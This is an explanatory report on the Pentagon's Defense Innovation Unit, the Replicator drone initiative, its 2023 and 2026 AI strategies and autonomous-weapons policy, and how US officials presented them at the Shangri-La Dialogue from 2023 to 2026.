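# Replicator and other US defence technology initiatives at the Shangri-La Dialogue

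## The Dialogue, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's AI strategies

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a yearly summit of defence ministers, senior officers and security officials in Singapore. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank with headquarters in London, has run it since 2002, over a weekend in late May or early June, at the hotel that gives the meeting its name. US defence secretaries usually attend. Between 2023 and 2026 they represented a Pentagon that was trying to bring new technology into service faster, and three of its efforts matter here. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is an office that finds commercial technology and helps bring it into military use. Replicator is an initiative to field thousands of cheap drones. The third effort is a pair of strategies, from 2023 and 2026, for adopting artificial intelligence across the department. None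 of them began in Singapore: Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator in Washington in August 2023. (The administration has called the Pentagon the Department of War since September 2025, and later documents carry that name.)

### What happens at the Dialogue

Ministers, chiefs of staff, legislators, academics, journalists and arms companies attend the Dialogue. China has sometimes sent its defence minister and sometimes a more junior delegation of officers and scholars. The meeting ends without a communiqué, so attending commits nobody to anything. How much weight an official's remarks carry depends a good deal on where they were made.

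A minister in a plenary session reads a prepared speech to the whole conference and then takes questions from the floor, sometimes from Chinese officers. IISS publishes the speech, which is good evidence of declared policy because the minister's staff have normally worked on the text. IISS also runs several panels at once, called special sessions, each with a handful of speakers on a narrower subject. A US speaker there may be an admiral or a mid-ranking civilian.

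Much of the business at the Dialogue happens on the sidelines, where ministers hold private bilateral meetings. Each government then issues its own account, and the two may differ. If the ministers sign a document, that also provides a record. Officials give interviews in Singapore during the Dialogue weekend too, but these are separate from Dialogue speeches. The only record of an interview is the quotations the reporter chose, which often answer questions about topics the official had not planned to raise.

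The Pentagon's own planning partly explains why US officials talk about drones and software at the Shangri-La Dialogue. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) treats faster adoption of AI as a way to strengthen deterrence against China, and deterrence works only if the other side hears about the capability. The strategy also commits the department to exporting key technologies to allies, making equipment work with theirs, and using international partnerships to reduce unit costs. In Singapore, the ministers who might buy, co-produce or host such systems sit in the same hall as the Chinese delegation. A speaker can therefore address both audiences at once, but cannot give a partner reassuring detail without also giving it to Chinese officers.

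### How the Defense Innovation Unit works

Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, set up the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015, originally as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, to give the Pentagon access to emerging commercial technology (Defense One, 2025). The unit works against a habit that its present director, Owen West, described to a House subcommittee in May 2026. He said the Pentagon had "long favored quality over quantity" in weapons, on the theory that expensive high technology beats strength in numbers (*Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, 2026).

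A Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) project starts when a service or regional command explains what its forces cannot do. DIU then looks for companies that already sell something close to a solution. According to DIU's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), the Replicator team began with Indo-Pacific Command, the US command whose region includes China and Taiwan, and asked which missions cheap autonomous systems should take on. It then surveyed the systems the services already had under way and judged them against a set of criteria. It planned to fill the remaining gaps from the market, beginning in December 2023 with a request for uncrewed aircraft not yet on contract.

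That request is called a "commercial solutions opening". DIU posts a short statement of the problem on its website instead of a long technical specification. Companies answer with a brief paper or slide deck, the best pitch in person, and DIU invites one or more to negotiate a full proposal. The winner receives a prototype agreement under a legal authority called "other transactions", which Congress exempted from most ordinary procurement rules. Military users then try the prototype. If it works, and if the original competition was open, a service can legally award a production contract without a second competition.

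DIU can find a drone and pay for its trial, but a military service normally has to find the money to buy it in quantity, train crews and keep spare parts, and many projects stall at this last step.

### The valley of death

Defence officials call the gap between a working prototype and funded production the "valley of death". The gap exists largely because planning, budgeting and appropriating money normally takes two years, so a prototype that succeeds this spring has no line in this year's budget and probably none in next year's. Large contractors can wait for the money, but start-ups may be unable to pay their staff in the meantime.

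Congress often makes the wait longer. When it misses its budget deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely freezes spending at the old amounts and on the old items. In *Move Fast and Scale*, their account of Replicator, former deputy defence secretary Hicks and her speechwriter, Sherman, estimate that by 2023 the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under such stopgaps since 2011. They also argue that the "valley of death" is really several valleys. An internal mapping exercise in 2021 found promising technology failing between basic research and advanced development, between prototype and official programme, and between official programme and production at a useful scale.

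Hicks and Sherman accept that the "valley of death" helps the military by weeding out weak ideas, but they complain that good ideas fail there too and that established suppliers have an unfair advantage. Of the first 23 projects that the Pentagon field-tested through an experimentation fund, nine (39 per cent) were mature enough to pass to the services. Whether that is a good rate depends on how many of the other 14 deserved to fail, which their figures do not fully show.

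During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates succeeded in getting tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles into service, and casualties among their passengers were about 75 per cent lower than in Humvees. Gates had an almost unlimited wartime budget and a vehicle that industry already knew how to build, while Hicks had neither advantage in trying to field autonomous drones in peacetime.

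One remedy was to move DIU up the hierarchy. The office had reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. In April 2023 Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed Doug Beck as director, reporting directly to the secretary, and gave Beck 90 days to assess the department's progress and propose a way ahead. By that autumn Beck was chairing the working group that supported a steering group under Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second most senior officer. This gave Beck regular access to people who could press a reluctant service to pay for production, but the services kept their own budgets, so Beck still had to persuade them. Hicks and Sherman judge the reforms of this period, which were their own work, a success.

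The arrangement did not last. Beck resigned in August 2025, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, became acting head, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *CTO to Lead Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). Michael said DIU would stay independent of the research office. Five months later, the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced West's appointment and its new status as a "field activity", a standing agency of the department. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* again places DIU under Michael for operations.

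West has since stepped away as well. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Vincent reports that West is on leave from DIU to run Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. In that job, West reports directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

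### The AI strategies of 2023 and 2026

The Pentagon published its Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, signed by Hicks, in November 2023. The strategy aims for "decision advantage", meaning that commanders and managers understand a situation and act on it faster than an opponent. Weapons are a small part of the strategy, which breaks decision advantage down into five outcomes, ranging from battlefield awareness and faster "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) to supply and office administration.

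The plan's methods are mostly organisational. Hicks described the department's needs as a pyramid with good data at the bottom, analysis above it and "Responsible AI" at the top. Six goals follow, covering data, useful applications, governance, computing infrastructure, partnerships and staff. Offices should adopt a tool that another part of the department already has, buy one if none exists, and build their own only as a last resort. They should also start small, so a user who asks for an advanced decision model might get a simple dashboard first and learn from it what to ask for next. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the work, but each service and agency sets its own pace. They have 60 days to name a responsible office, which is the plan's only firm deadline.

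Hegseth's six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026 reads very differently. It was one of three he issued that day, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) notes. In the memorandum, the Department of War (2026) sets out to become an "AI-first" fighting force through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a named leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

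Both documents rely on shared data, interchangeable software and commercial suppliers, and both emphasise speed, but they treat risk differently. Hicks wanted test experts to work with developers and users so that each release would reduce risk a little and earn its users' trust. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He considers moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". New models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". Responsible AI, the top of Hicks's pyramid, still appears in Hegseth's document, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

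Hegseth's strategy also gives allies less space than Hicks's did. Hicks made partnerships, including foreign ones, a separate goal, while Hegseth includes one sentence about drawing on allies' capabilities and investments to support shared objectives. A US official discussing joint work on AI in Singapore in 2026 therefore had less strategy text to cite than one doing so in 2024.

The 2026 memo follows the 2023 strategy but does not formally supersede it. Hicks's 2023 strategy states that it supersedes the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. Hegseth's memo neither names nor repeals Hicks's strategy, and orders the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, written after the memo, cites both documents as authority.

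### A strategy, a weapons policy and a shopping list

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs whether a machine may choose whom to shoot at, which neither AI strategy decides. Carter first issued the directive in 2012, and Hicks reissued it in January 2023. Replicator is a programme for getting hardware to the troops. News coverage tends to bring all three together. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) moves from software that predicts aircraft maintenance to a fleet of cheap drones to fully autonomous killing. The connection is partly justified, because buying thousands of drones forces officials to decide which AI they trust.

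The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out some tasks without continuous human control, such as a boat that steers itself around a harbour. "Autonomous weapon system" is a much narrower term. The directive defines it as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

Three examples show where the lines fall.

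- **An AI tool that sorts logistics data.** This is the AI strategies' home ground. The directive leaves out systems that are not weapons, and a drone programme has no reason to buy it.
- **A remotely piloted drone.** A drone programme could buy one, even if it contained no AI at all. If it is unarmed, the directive does not apply. If it carries a missile that homes in on a target the pilot has picked, the weapon is "semi-autonomous": the directive's rules on design and testing apply, but no special approval is necessary.
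- **A drone that selects its own target.** If it is armed, this is an autonomous weapon, even when a supervisor can call off the attack. Telling it to strike any tank of a certain model does not count as a human selecting the target, because the directive treats a type of tank as a general class. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before it enters service.

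Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". It does not ban any category of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each shot. A commander's judgment about where and when to release a drone could satisfy the wording, even if no human decides which vehicle it hits. Bajak reports that officials say humans will always be in control, which is more than the text requires. Outsiders also have little way to check how the Pentagon applies the directive. In 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman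 would not tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little about its practice.

The newest software, Hegseth's Agent Network, is meant to handle tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which brings an AI adoption project close to weapons policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat such a software chain as a weapon system in its own right and rewrite its definitions to match. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes a more modest change, keeping the existing categories but tightening them.

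The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, as CSIS explains. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the dangers of any revision that sped up fielding, reduced testing or restricted human judgment. By July a Senate committee had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though committee approval alone does not make them law.

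The update was still pending in late July, and public evidence does not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September 2026. The 2023 wording was in force at all four Dialogues from 2023 to 2026, but it may have changed by December 2026.

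## Replicator: thousands of cheap autonomous systems in two years

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks told a defence industry conference in Washington that the United States would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023), she said China's biggest military advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The Pentagon would answer with "mass of our own", using machines that are "small, smart, cheap, and many" and harder to plan for and hit.

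David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, made the same argument more bluntly on a panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He said that the United States could not out-build China and that its technological lead was shrinking, so autonomous systems were a way to "make yourself bigger than you are".

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes two ways that cheap drones are supposed to offset mass. They spread a force's combat power over many objects, so no single hit destroys much of it. They can also cost more to shoot down than to build. To take invented figures, a defender who fires a $1 million interceptor missile at a $100,000 drone spends ten times what the drone cost. Both effects depend on drones that can reach the fight and do enough damage that the enemy has to shoot at them. Hicks did not propose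 scrapping aircraft carriers, and said that the country still benefited from its large and expensive platforms.

Hicks gave more detail at a second conference on 6 September. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she described floating solar-powered sensor pods, ground robots that scout ahead of troops, and satellites launched scores at a time. She also said Replicator would not be a new "program of record" (an acquisition programme with its own budget line), create new bureaucracy, or need new money in fiscal 2024.

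### What counts as attritable

Replicator differs from older drone programmes in that its systems are meant to be "attritable". Joseph Clark's *Innovation Strategy to Counter China's Military Buildup* (2023), the Pentagon's news report of the launch, describes attritable platforms as uncrewed and cheap enough that commanders can tolerate more risk in using them. The definition includes no price, so deciding which platforms qualify is a matter of judgment.

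Small reconnaissance drones easily qualify as attritable, because a unit that flies one over an enemy position would like it back but can carry on without it. The Replicator team bought two models, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works.

The Switchblade 600, the first Replicator system that officials named, is a "loitering munition", which circles until it has a target and then dives into it and explodes. The Pentagon counts it as attritable, but "expendable" would be more exact, because every successful attack destroys the aircraft and its operator never decides whether to risk it. How much use the Pentagon gets from "multiple thousands" of systems therefore depends on the mix, since each reconnaissance drone may fly many missions but each Switchblade can strike only once.

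Large uncrewed aircraft are the hardest to classify as attritable or not. The Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will accompany crewed fighters. A commander would rather lose one of these than a pilot, but that does not make it cheap enough to lose often. The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) explains that the Air Force had begun to speak of "affordable mass" because "attritable" suggested that the service was more willing to lose aircraft than it was. Hicks and Sherman recall that at the first meeting of Replicator's steering group, one service leader asked for a definition that would not conflict with the service's other modernisation plans.

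### How the Pentagon chose and bought the systems

Hicks signed a charter on the day of the launch speech. It directed the steering group to work on one military problem at a time, in 18-month sprints, and set four conditions for choosing each problem. The problem had to matter to the joint force, not just one service. Existing work on it had to be going too slowly. Commanders had to need a solution in less than one full cycle of the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Finally, emerging commercial technology had to offer a way to speed up the work.

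Attritable autonomy comfortably met the first three conditions. Indo-Pacific Command had put such systems at the top of its list of what it wanted DIU to accelerate. Progress had been slow for years. The Navy had spent more than a decade on a carrier drone for surveillance and strike missions, and ended up with a refuelling tanker. Meeting the fourth condition was more of a hope. Hicks and Sherman concede that the American industry was immature and that DJI, a Chinese company, had all but cornered the commercial market for small drones. Replicator was partly an attempt to create the suppliers it needed.

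The steering group, which Hicks led with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met every quarter and made the decisions. DIU, which Hicks called the "engine room", found out where a purchase was stuck and brought together the people who could resolve the problem. The military services made the purchases.

Leaving the services in charge was partly a concession to Senate appropriators, who distrusted funds run from the defence secretary's office. It was also an attempt at reform. Hicks and Sherman thought that Robert Gates, who had run a wartime surveillance task force centrally, had got equipment to the troops but changed little in the services' own buying offices. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's principal deputy director, told the Brookings panel that each organisation did its usual work, only faster and with more collaboration. She admitted that this was harder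 to manage than having DIU do the work itself.

The speed was meant to come from the order of the paperwork. Normally a regional command states a need, the Joint Staff checks it and a service checks it again, each passing a memo to the next office. Matching needs to equipment in this way can take one to two years. The Replicator teams put the same people on a secure call and had them confirm the requirement together. While they did so, other staff worked out how many drones a factory could build, what each would cost, and which existing contracts the services could use. The steering group first met in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first batch of systems that December. (Hicks and Sherman misdate the September meeting to 2025, and do the same to a speech Hicks gave in August 2024.)

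Officials looked for promising drone programmes that faced some barrier, or that could deliver sooner or in larger numbers with Replicator's help. Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that programmes already on track would proceed as planned, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*.

Replicator's effect is hard to isolate. The Army was already preparing to buy the Switchblade 600, so critics called Replicator redundant. Hicks replied, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny*, that the initiative was meant to reinforce good work already under way. Kumar's recollection that Switchblades were still coming off the line in single digits before Replicator supports Hicks's case a little.

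### What it cost

For six months Hicks would not say how much Replicator would cost. In March 2024 she said the Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it, split roughly equally between fiscal 2024 and 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

Spread over 3,000 systems, $1 billion comes to about $333,000 each, or $100,000 each if spread over 10,000. Both averages are rough. Some of the money went on software, data and testing, which left less for each drone. But Hicks required whoever nominated hardware for the second batch to find the money for it, so total spending on Replicator systems may have exceeded $1 billion.

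In their 2026 history, Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks publicly described the cost as "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget", which would be more than $4 billion a year. The trade publication Defense Daily quoted her in November 2023 as saying "something like less than .5 percent", which is true but very loose. By August 2024 she was using 0.059 percent, which matches $500 million in a budget of about $850 billion. The history's version omits "less than" and so overstates the programme's annual cost about eightfold.

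The first year's money came from moving existing funds. The Congressional Research Service counts a request to shift $300 million of fiscal 2023 money, plus $200 million in the fiscal 2024 appropriations. Hicks and Sherman say the two overlap because Senate appropriators cancelled the accounts the Pentagon had offered up and put the money into the 2024 law. They add that the law's figure, "more than $200,000,000", was deliberately lower than the real total. Outsiders therefore cannot reconstruct the first year's spending from public documents. In the second year Congress passed no regular defence appropriation. A separate law of July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman read as filling the gap.

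### The criticisms

Hicks and Sherman answer most of Replicator's critics in their history, but they are judging their own programme. Hicks conceived and ran it, and Sherman helped name it and write the speech that launched it.

The first complaints were about secrecy. Hicks had warned at the launch that the Pentagon would be "cagey", particularly towards China. Members of Congress complained that they could not get information, and one potential supplier called the approach "very disorganized and confusing". The officials who ran Replicator reply that they chose to publish the aim and deadline, which might deter China, while withholding details that might help it. By August 2024 officials had given Congress nearly 40 briefings. Those who ran the programme also admit to some muddle. DIU turned out to have no authority to classify information, so another office had to write Replicator's secrecy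 rules, which were not ready until spring 2024.

The case for keeping the drones' ranges, software and launch sites secret is reasonable. But the secrecy also covers how many drones the troops have received, which is the number Hicks had asked the public to judge Replicator by.

Critics complained that nobody knew whose funding would be cut to pay for Replicator. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military innovation, feared that it would take money from long-range anti-ship missiles, which matter more in a war over Taiwan. Hicks promised that it would not. The two authors say the Pentagon took the money from accounts that were underspending, and they now think that giving a total earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. That seems right, since much of the hostility in late 2023 was about funding.

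Gallagher opened an October 2023 hearing by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work (House Armed Services Committee, 2023). Two of the witnesses doubted the schedule. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, testified that the Pentagon could buy that quickly only in rare cases outside its normal budget rules. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, saw "little evidence" that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of useful systems in two years, because small past orders had given companies no reason to expand their factories. The Washington Times (2023) reported this alongside a reply from Doug Beck, DIU's director, who said, "We will meet the timeline".

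Hicks and Sherman say that their team checked beforehand whether enough suitable systems were already in the budget, and concluded that the goal was ambitious but realistic. They do not publish the analysis, and it does not address Bryan Clark's other point, that Replicator was wrong to focus on numbers. He wanted it to seek an advantage in new ways of using and commanding forces, which would make the Americans harder for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to predict. Kumar partly agreed. She told the Brookings panel that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to orchestrate them, which was why DIU put so much of its money into software. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether the chosen systems can fly far enough, and in bad enough weather, to be useful in the Pacific. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an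 inquiry into such questions in July 2024.

Other critics worried about lethal autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* treated the launch as a decision about weapons, and Bajak reported that it might hasten decisions on machines that kill without human approval. Hicks had pledged in the launch speech to develop Replicator systems under the Pentagon's "responsible and ethical approach" to AI. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, applied to them as to any others.

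The 2026 history contains little about human control of these systems, which is a real gap. The second batch included software to let different drones work together, and one official said its purpose was "to create lethal effects". Human control is hardest to keep when a group of drones coordinates its own attack, perhaps with its radio links jammed. No public document establishes whether any Replicator system selects its own targets.

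### Deliveries against the target

Hicks announced the first batch in May 2024, naming only the Switchblade 600, and deliveries began within weeks. By August some units had finished training on the new drones, according to Defense One's *Replicator passes a milestone as some troops complete training* (2024). Hicks said then that the programme was on track to reach "multiple thousands" by the end of August 2025. In January 2025, days before leaving office, she said again that it was on track.

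The Pentagon disclosed the most in November 2024, when it announced the second batch. It said that it had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry, with more than 50 subcontractors also involved. These figures show that the money reached new suppliers, but they do not include the number of drones delivered. The systems the Pentagon has confirmed over time include the Altius-600, another loitering munition, as well as the two reconnaissance drones and unnamed uncrewed boats.

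The only such number comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator's first round at DIU and left in June 2025. Allen told the Brookings panel that August that the team had delivered "hundreds of drones" to the troops by the time he left, and had put thousands more on contract, which were still in production. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". The Congressional Research Service also reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025, but its source is the same panel, so it does not independently confirm Allen's number.

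Hicks had set a stricter standard in November 2023, when she told reporters to ask only whether the department had fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Contracts do not count under that test, so the Pentagon would have had to go from hundreds of drones to several thousand in the ten weeks or so after Allen left. Nobody has published evidence that it did. Hicks and Sherman, who had no inside access by then, write that they "cannot say for sure", and that the goal may have been met since. They mention that wind and wildfires in California disrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

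The public record therefore does not show that the Pentagon met the two-year target. The available evidence suggests that it fell short, although a classified count could show otherwise.

Replicator would still have value if it missed its target number. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had taken over a unit with no modern drones and, a year later, counted Replicator's drones among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing the drones' faults. Allen thought land forces needed roughly ten times what Replicator had delivered. He expected its biggest effect to be at sea, where it had pushed the Navy to buy uncrewed boats from new companies.

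### Replicator 2 and the successor organisations

Replicator was always meant to be a method as well as a product. In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, chose defence against small drones as the second problem for it to address, and ordered the department to protect its most important bases and concentrations of troops. Hicks and Grady involved the services much earlier than in the first round, when they had kept the choice within a small group to stop anyone from watering it down. Some officials had resented this.

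Pete Hegseth kept both rounds going but moved them. In late August 2025 he put Replicator 2's resources into a new counter-drone organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. Replicator 1 passed from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal reported the move in September 2025 and gave delays as one of the reasons.

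That December a moderator asked Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, what had become of Replicator. "It's alive," Paparo said, adding that his forces were exercising with it in secure locations. Because he was the main customer, his answer is good evidence that the programme survived the change of administration, but he gave no numbers.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West's Project Agincourt is preparing for this new headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it will have "service-like authorities" and that each military department is introducing specialist careers in autonomous warfare.

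Under Replicator, Hicks left purchasing with the services, hoping to change their habits, whereas Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations" and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. The Pentagon still needs Congress to pass legislation for the command.

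## What US officials said and signed in Singapore, 2023 to 2026

At the Shangri-La Dialogue, US officials can name a programme from the podium, sign an agreement about it with another government, announce it to reporters outside the formal sessions, or describe it in an interview. News coverage tends to describe all four as happening "at the Shangri-La Dialogue". The distinction matters for drones and AI because much of what US officials did about them in Singapore happened away from the podium.

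### Austin's speech in 2023

Lloyd Austin addressed the Dialogue in early June 2023, about twelve weeks before Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, so his speech does not mention the initiative. It also does not mention DIU, which is a little more surprising because Austin had made the unit report directly to him only two months earlier. Doug Beck's 90-day review was still running, which may be why Austin left it out.

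In the prepared text of *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific*, Austin (2023) mentioned uncrewed aircraft twice. He included them with F-35 and F-22 fighters in a $61 billion request for air power, and he said the United States was working with Japan on "uncrewed combat air systems". He described an initiative with India on critical and emerging technology, through which the two countries could explore developing major equipment together. He praised AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, mainly for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Most of this hardware is expensive and comes in small numbers, and nothing in the speech resembles Hicks's later case for large numbers of cheap systems.

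Artificial intelligence came up only when John Chipman, then head of IISS, asked the first question. He noted how quickly Ukraine's forces had absorbed a wide range of new systems and asked what AI, quantum technology, cyber capabilities and uncrewed vehicles could do for deterrence in Asia. Austin replied that the Pentagon was pursuing quantum computing, AI and "edge computing", which means processing data close to where sensors collect it. He spent most of his answer on management, saying that his staff had matched the budget to the strategy "line by line almost", that he had created the post of chief digital and AI officer, and that he was telling industry what the department needed, which "remains a work in progress".

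Austin did not address the uncrewed vehicles Chipman mentioned in his question. He would have given the same answer whether he was protecting an unannounced programme or had little to announce, so the exchange is not evidence either way about what he knew of Replicator in June.

### The agreement between DIU and Singapore

The strongest link between the Dialogue and any of the Pentagon's three efforts is the Memorandum of Understanding for Defence Innovation Cooperation, which Beck signed with Singapore's chief defence scientist, Tan Peng Yam, on 31 May 2024. Austin and Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, watched the signing and then held their bilateral meeting. Austin also met China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, that day, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). He gave his plenary speech the next morning.

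The agreement lets the two defence establishments look together for commercial technology that could solve problems their militaries share. *Factsheet* (2024), from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), lists maritime security and defence against drones as the two priorities. Both suit an island state beside one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. DIU acts for the Pentagon, and the ministry's Future Systems and Technology Directorate acts for Singapore. The agreement extends a long relationship, as the two countries have had a committee on defence technology and procurement since 2000.

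The two governments described the memorandum slightly differently. MINDEF's *United States Secretary of Defense calls on Minister for Defence* (2024) gives AI and autonomy as examples of the technologies the memorandum covers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meetings* refers only to "emerging dual-use technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The two accounts are compatible, but one illustrative phrase is weak grounds for calling the memorandum an AI agreement. Neither government mentioned Replicator, a budget, a quantity of equipment or a delivery date.

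An agreement specifically about AI followed in July, during Ng's visit to Washington rather than at the Dialogue. Connected to India (2024) reports that Brigadier-General Yew Chee Leung, a senior official in Singapore's ministry, and Radha Iyengar Plumb, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, signed a statement of intent on data, analytics and AI. It covers responsible AI, data quality and the management of skilled staff, all of which Hicks's 2023 strategy also addressed. According to DoD ManTech (2024), Austin said during the same visit that the May memorandum would help both countries "source cutting-edge technology quickly and effectively".

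In September 2024, DIU and the Singaporeans launched a joint competition for companies. Defense Innovation Unit's *U.S.-Singapore Joint Challenge Launched to Identify Resilient Communications* (2024) describes it as the first collaboration under their memorandum. They wanted a way for ships close to shore to continuously detect, track, identify and disrupt unauthorised drones, and communications that would keep small commercial drones connected during disaster relief. In the same month, Austin chose defence against small drones as the subject of Replicator 2.

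Two start-ups, Mistral Inc. and Zoltix, took first place, and Defense Innovation Unit's *Mistral Inc., Zoltix Win U.S.-Singapore Joint Challenge for UAS Technology* (2025) puts their awards at $150,000 in total. At the rough averages worked out earlier for Replicator, that would buy one drone at most. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the money rewarded a pitch and was not meant to buy equipment in quantity. It does show that the work was at an early stage, with the whole "valley of death" still ahead of the winners.

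The cooperation has since moved partly outside DIU. Cap Vista, an investment arm of Singapore's defence technology agency, invites companies to find and remove dangers to vessels in crowded sea lanes and port approaches through its *Joint Challenge on Rapid Detection and Mitigation of Maritime Hazards*. The American partner is a different Pentagon office, Capability Development and Integration.

### Austin's 2024 speech and the Statement of Principles

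When Austin spoke on 1 June 2024, he had several recent developments in drones and commercial technology to draw on. Replicator was nine months old, Hicks had announced its first batch of systems in May, and DIU's director had signed an agreement in the same hotel the previous afternoon.

Austin spoke mainly about alliances. He said experts used to describe Asian security as a hub with spokes, with Washington in the middle and a separate tie to each ally. He now saw a "new convergence", in which the allies also worked with one another. The industrial examples in the account by IISS (2024) are an interceptor against hypersonic missiles that the United States was developing with Japan, and fighter engines and armoured vehicles that it planned to produce with India. The account does not mention Replicator, DIU, drones or AI. Because it is a summary, it might leave out a passing reference, but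 it would probably include a main theme. The four people who questioned Austin did not raise these subjects either. They asked about South Korean nuclear submarines, a possible death at sea in the Philippines' dispute with China, a NATO-like alliance in Asia, and relations with Beijing.

The day before Austin spoke, the United States endorsed the Statement of Principles for Indo-Pacific Defense Industrial Base Collaboration. The statement followed consultations with allies and partners, including talks in Honolulu, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Endorsing a Statement of Principles for Indo-Pacific Defense Industrial Base Collaboration* (2024). Austin told the conference that "we're breaking down national barriers and better integrating our defense industries". He presented the statement as further proof that the allies were drawing closer, as reported in Breaking Defense's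 *Defense Secretary Austin promotes new unique Pacific network of partnerships* (2024). Canada's defence minister, Bill Blair, told the conference the next day that his country would join the effort.

The statement of principles dealt with practical obstacles, though it did not order any equipment. The Australian Naval Institute (2024) quotes its passages on intellectual property, industry and capital. An ally cannot build or repair an American system without the right to use its designs, and a manufacturer will not expand a factory without money and some prospect of orders. Replicator had already run into the second problem in the United States, where suppliers of small drones were few and immature. Partners in Asia could in principle add to those suppliers, although Austin seems not to have made that connection in public.

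At a news briefing during the Dialogue, he did mention the Singapore agreement, listing it alongside the Statement of Principles, the interceptor project with Japan, and work with Australia and Japan on air and missile defence (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024). The public therefore heard about DIU's work through a signing ceremony, official press statements and a briefing, while the plenary audience heard about the larger partnerships.

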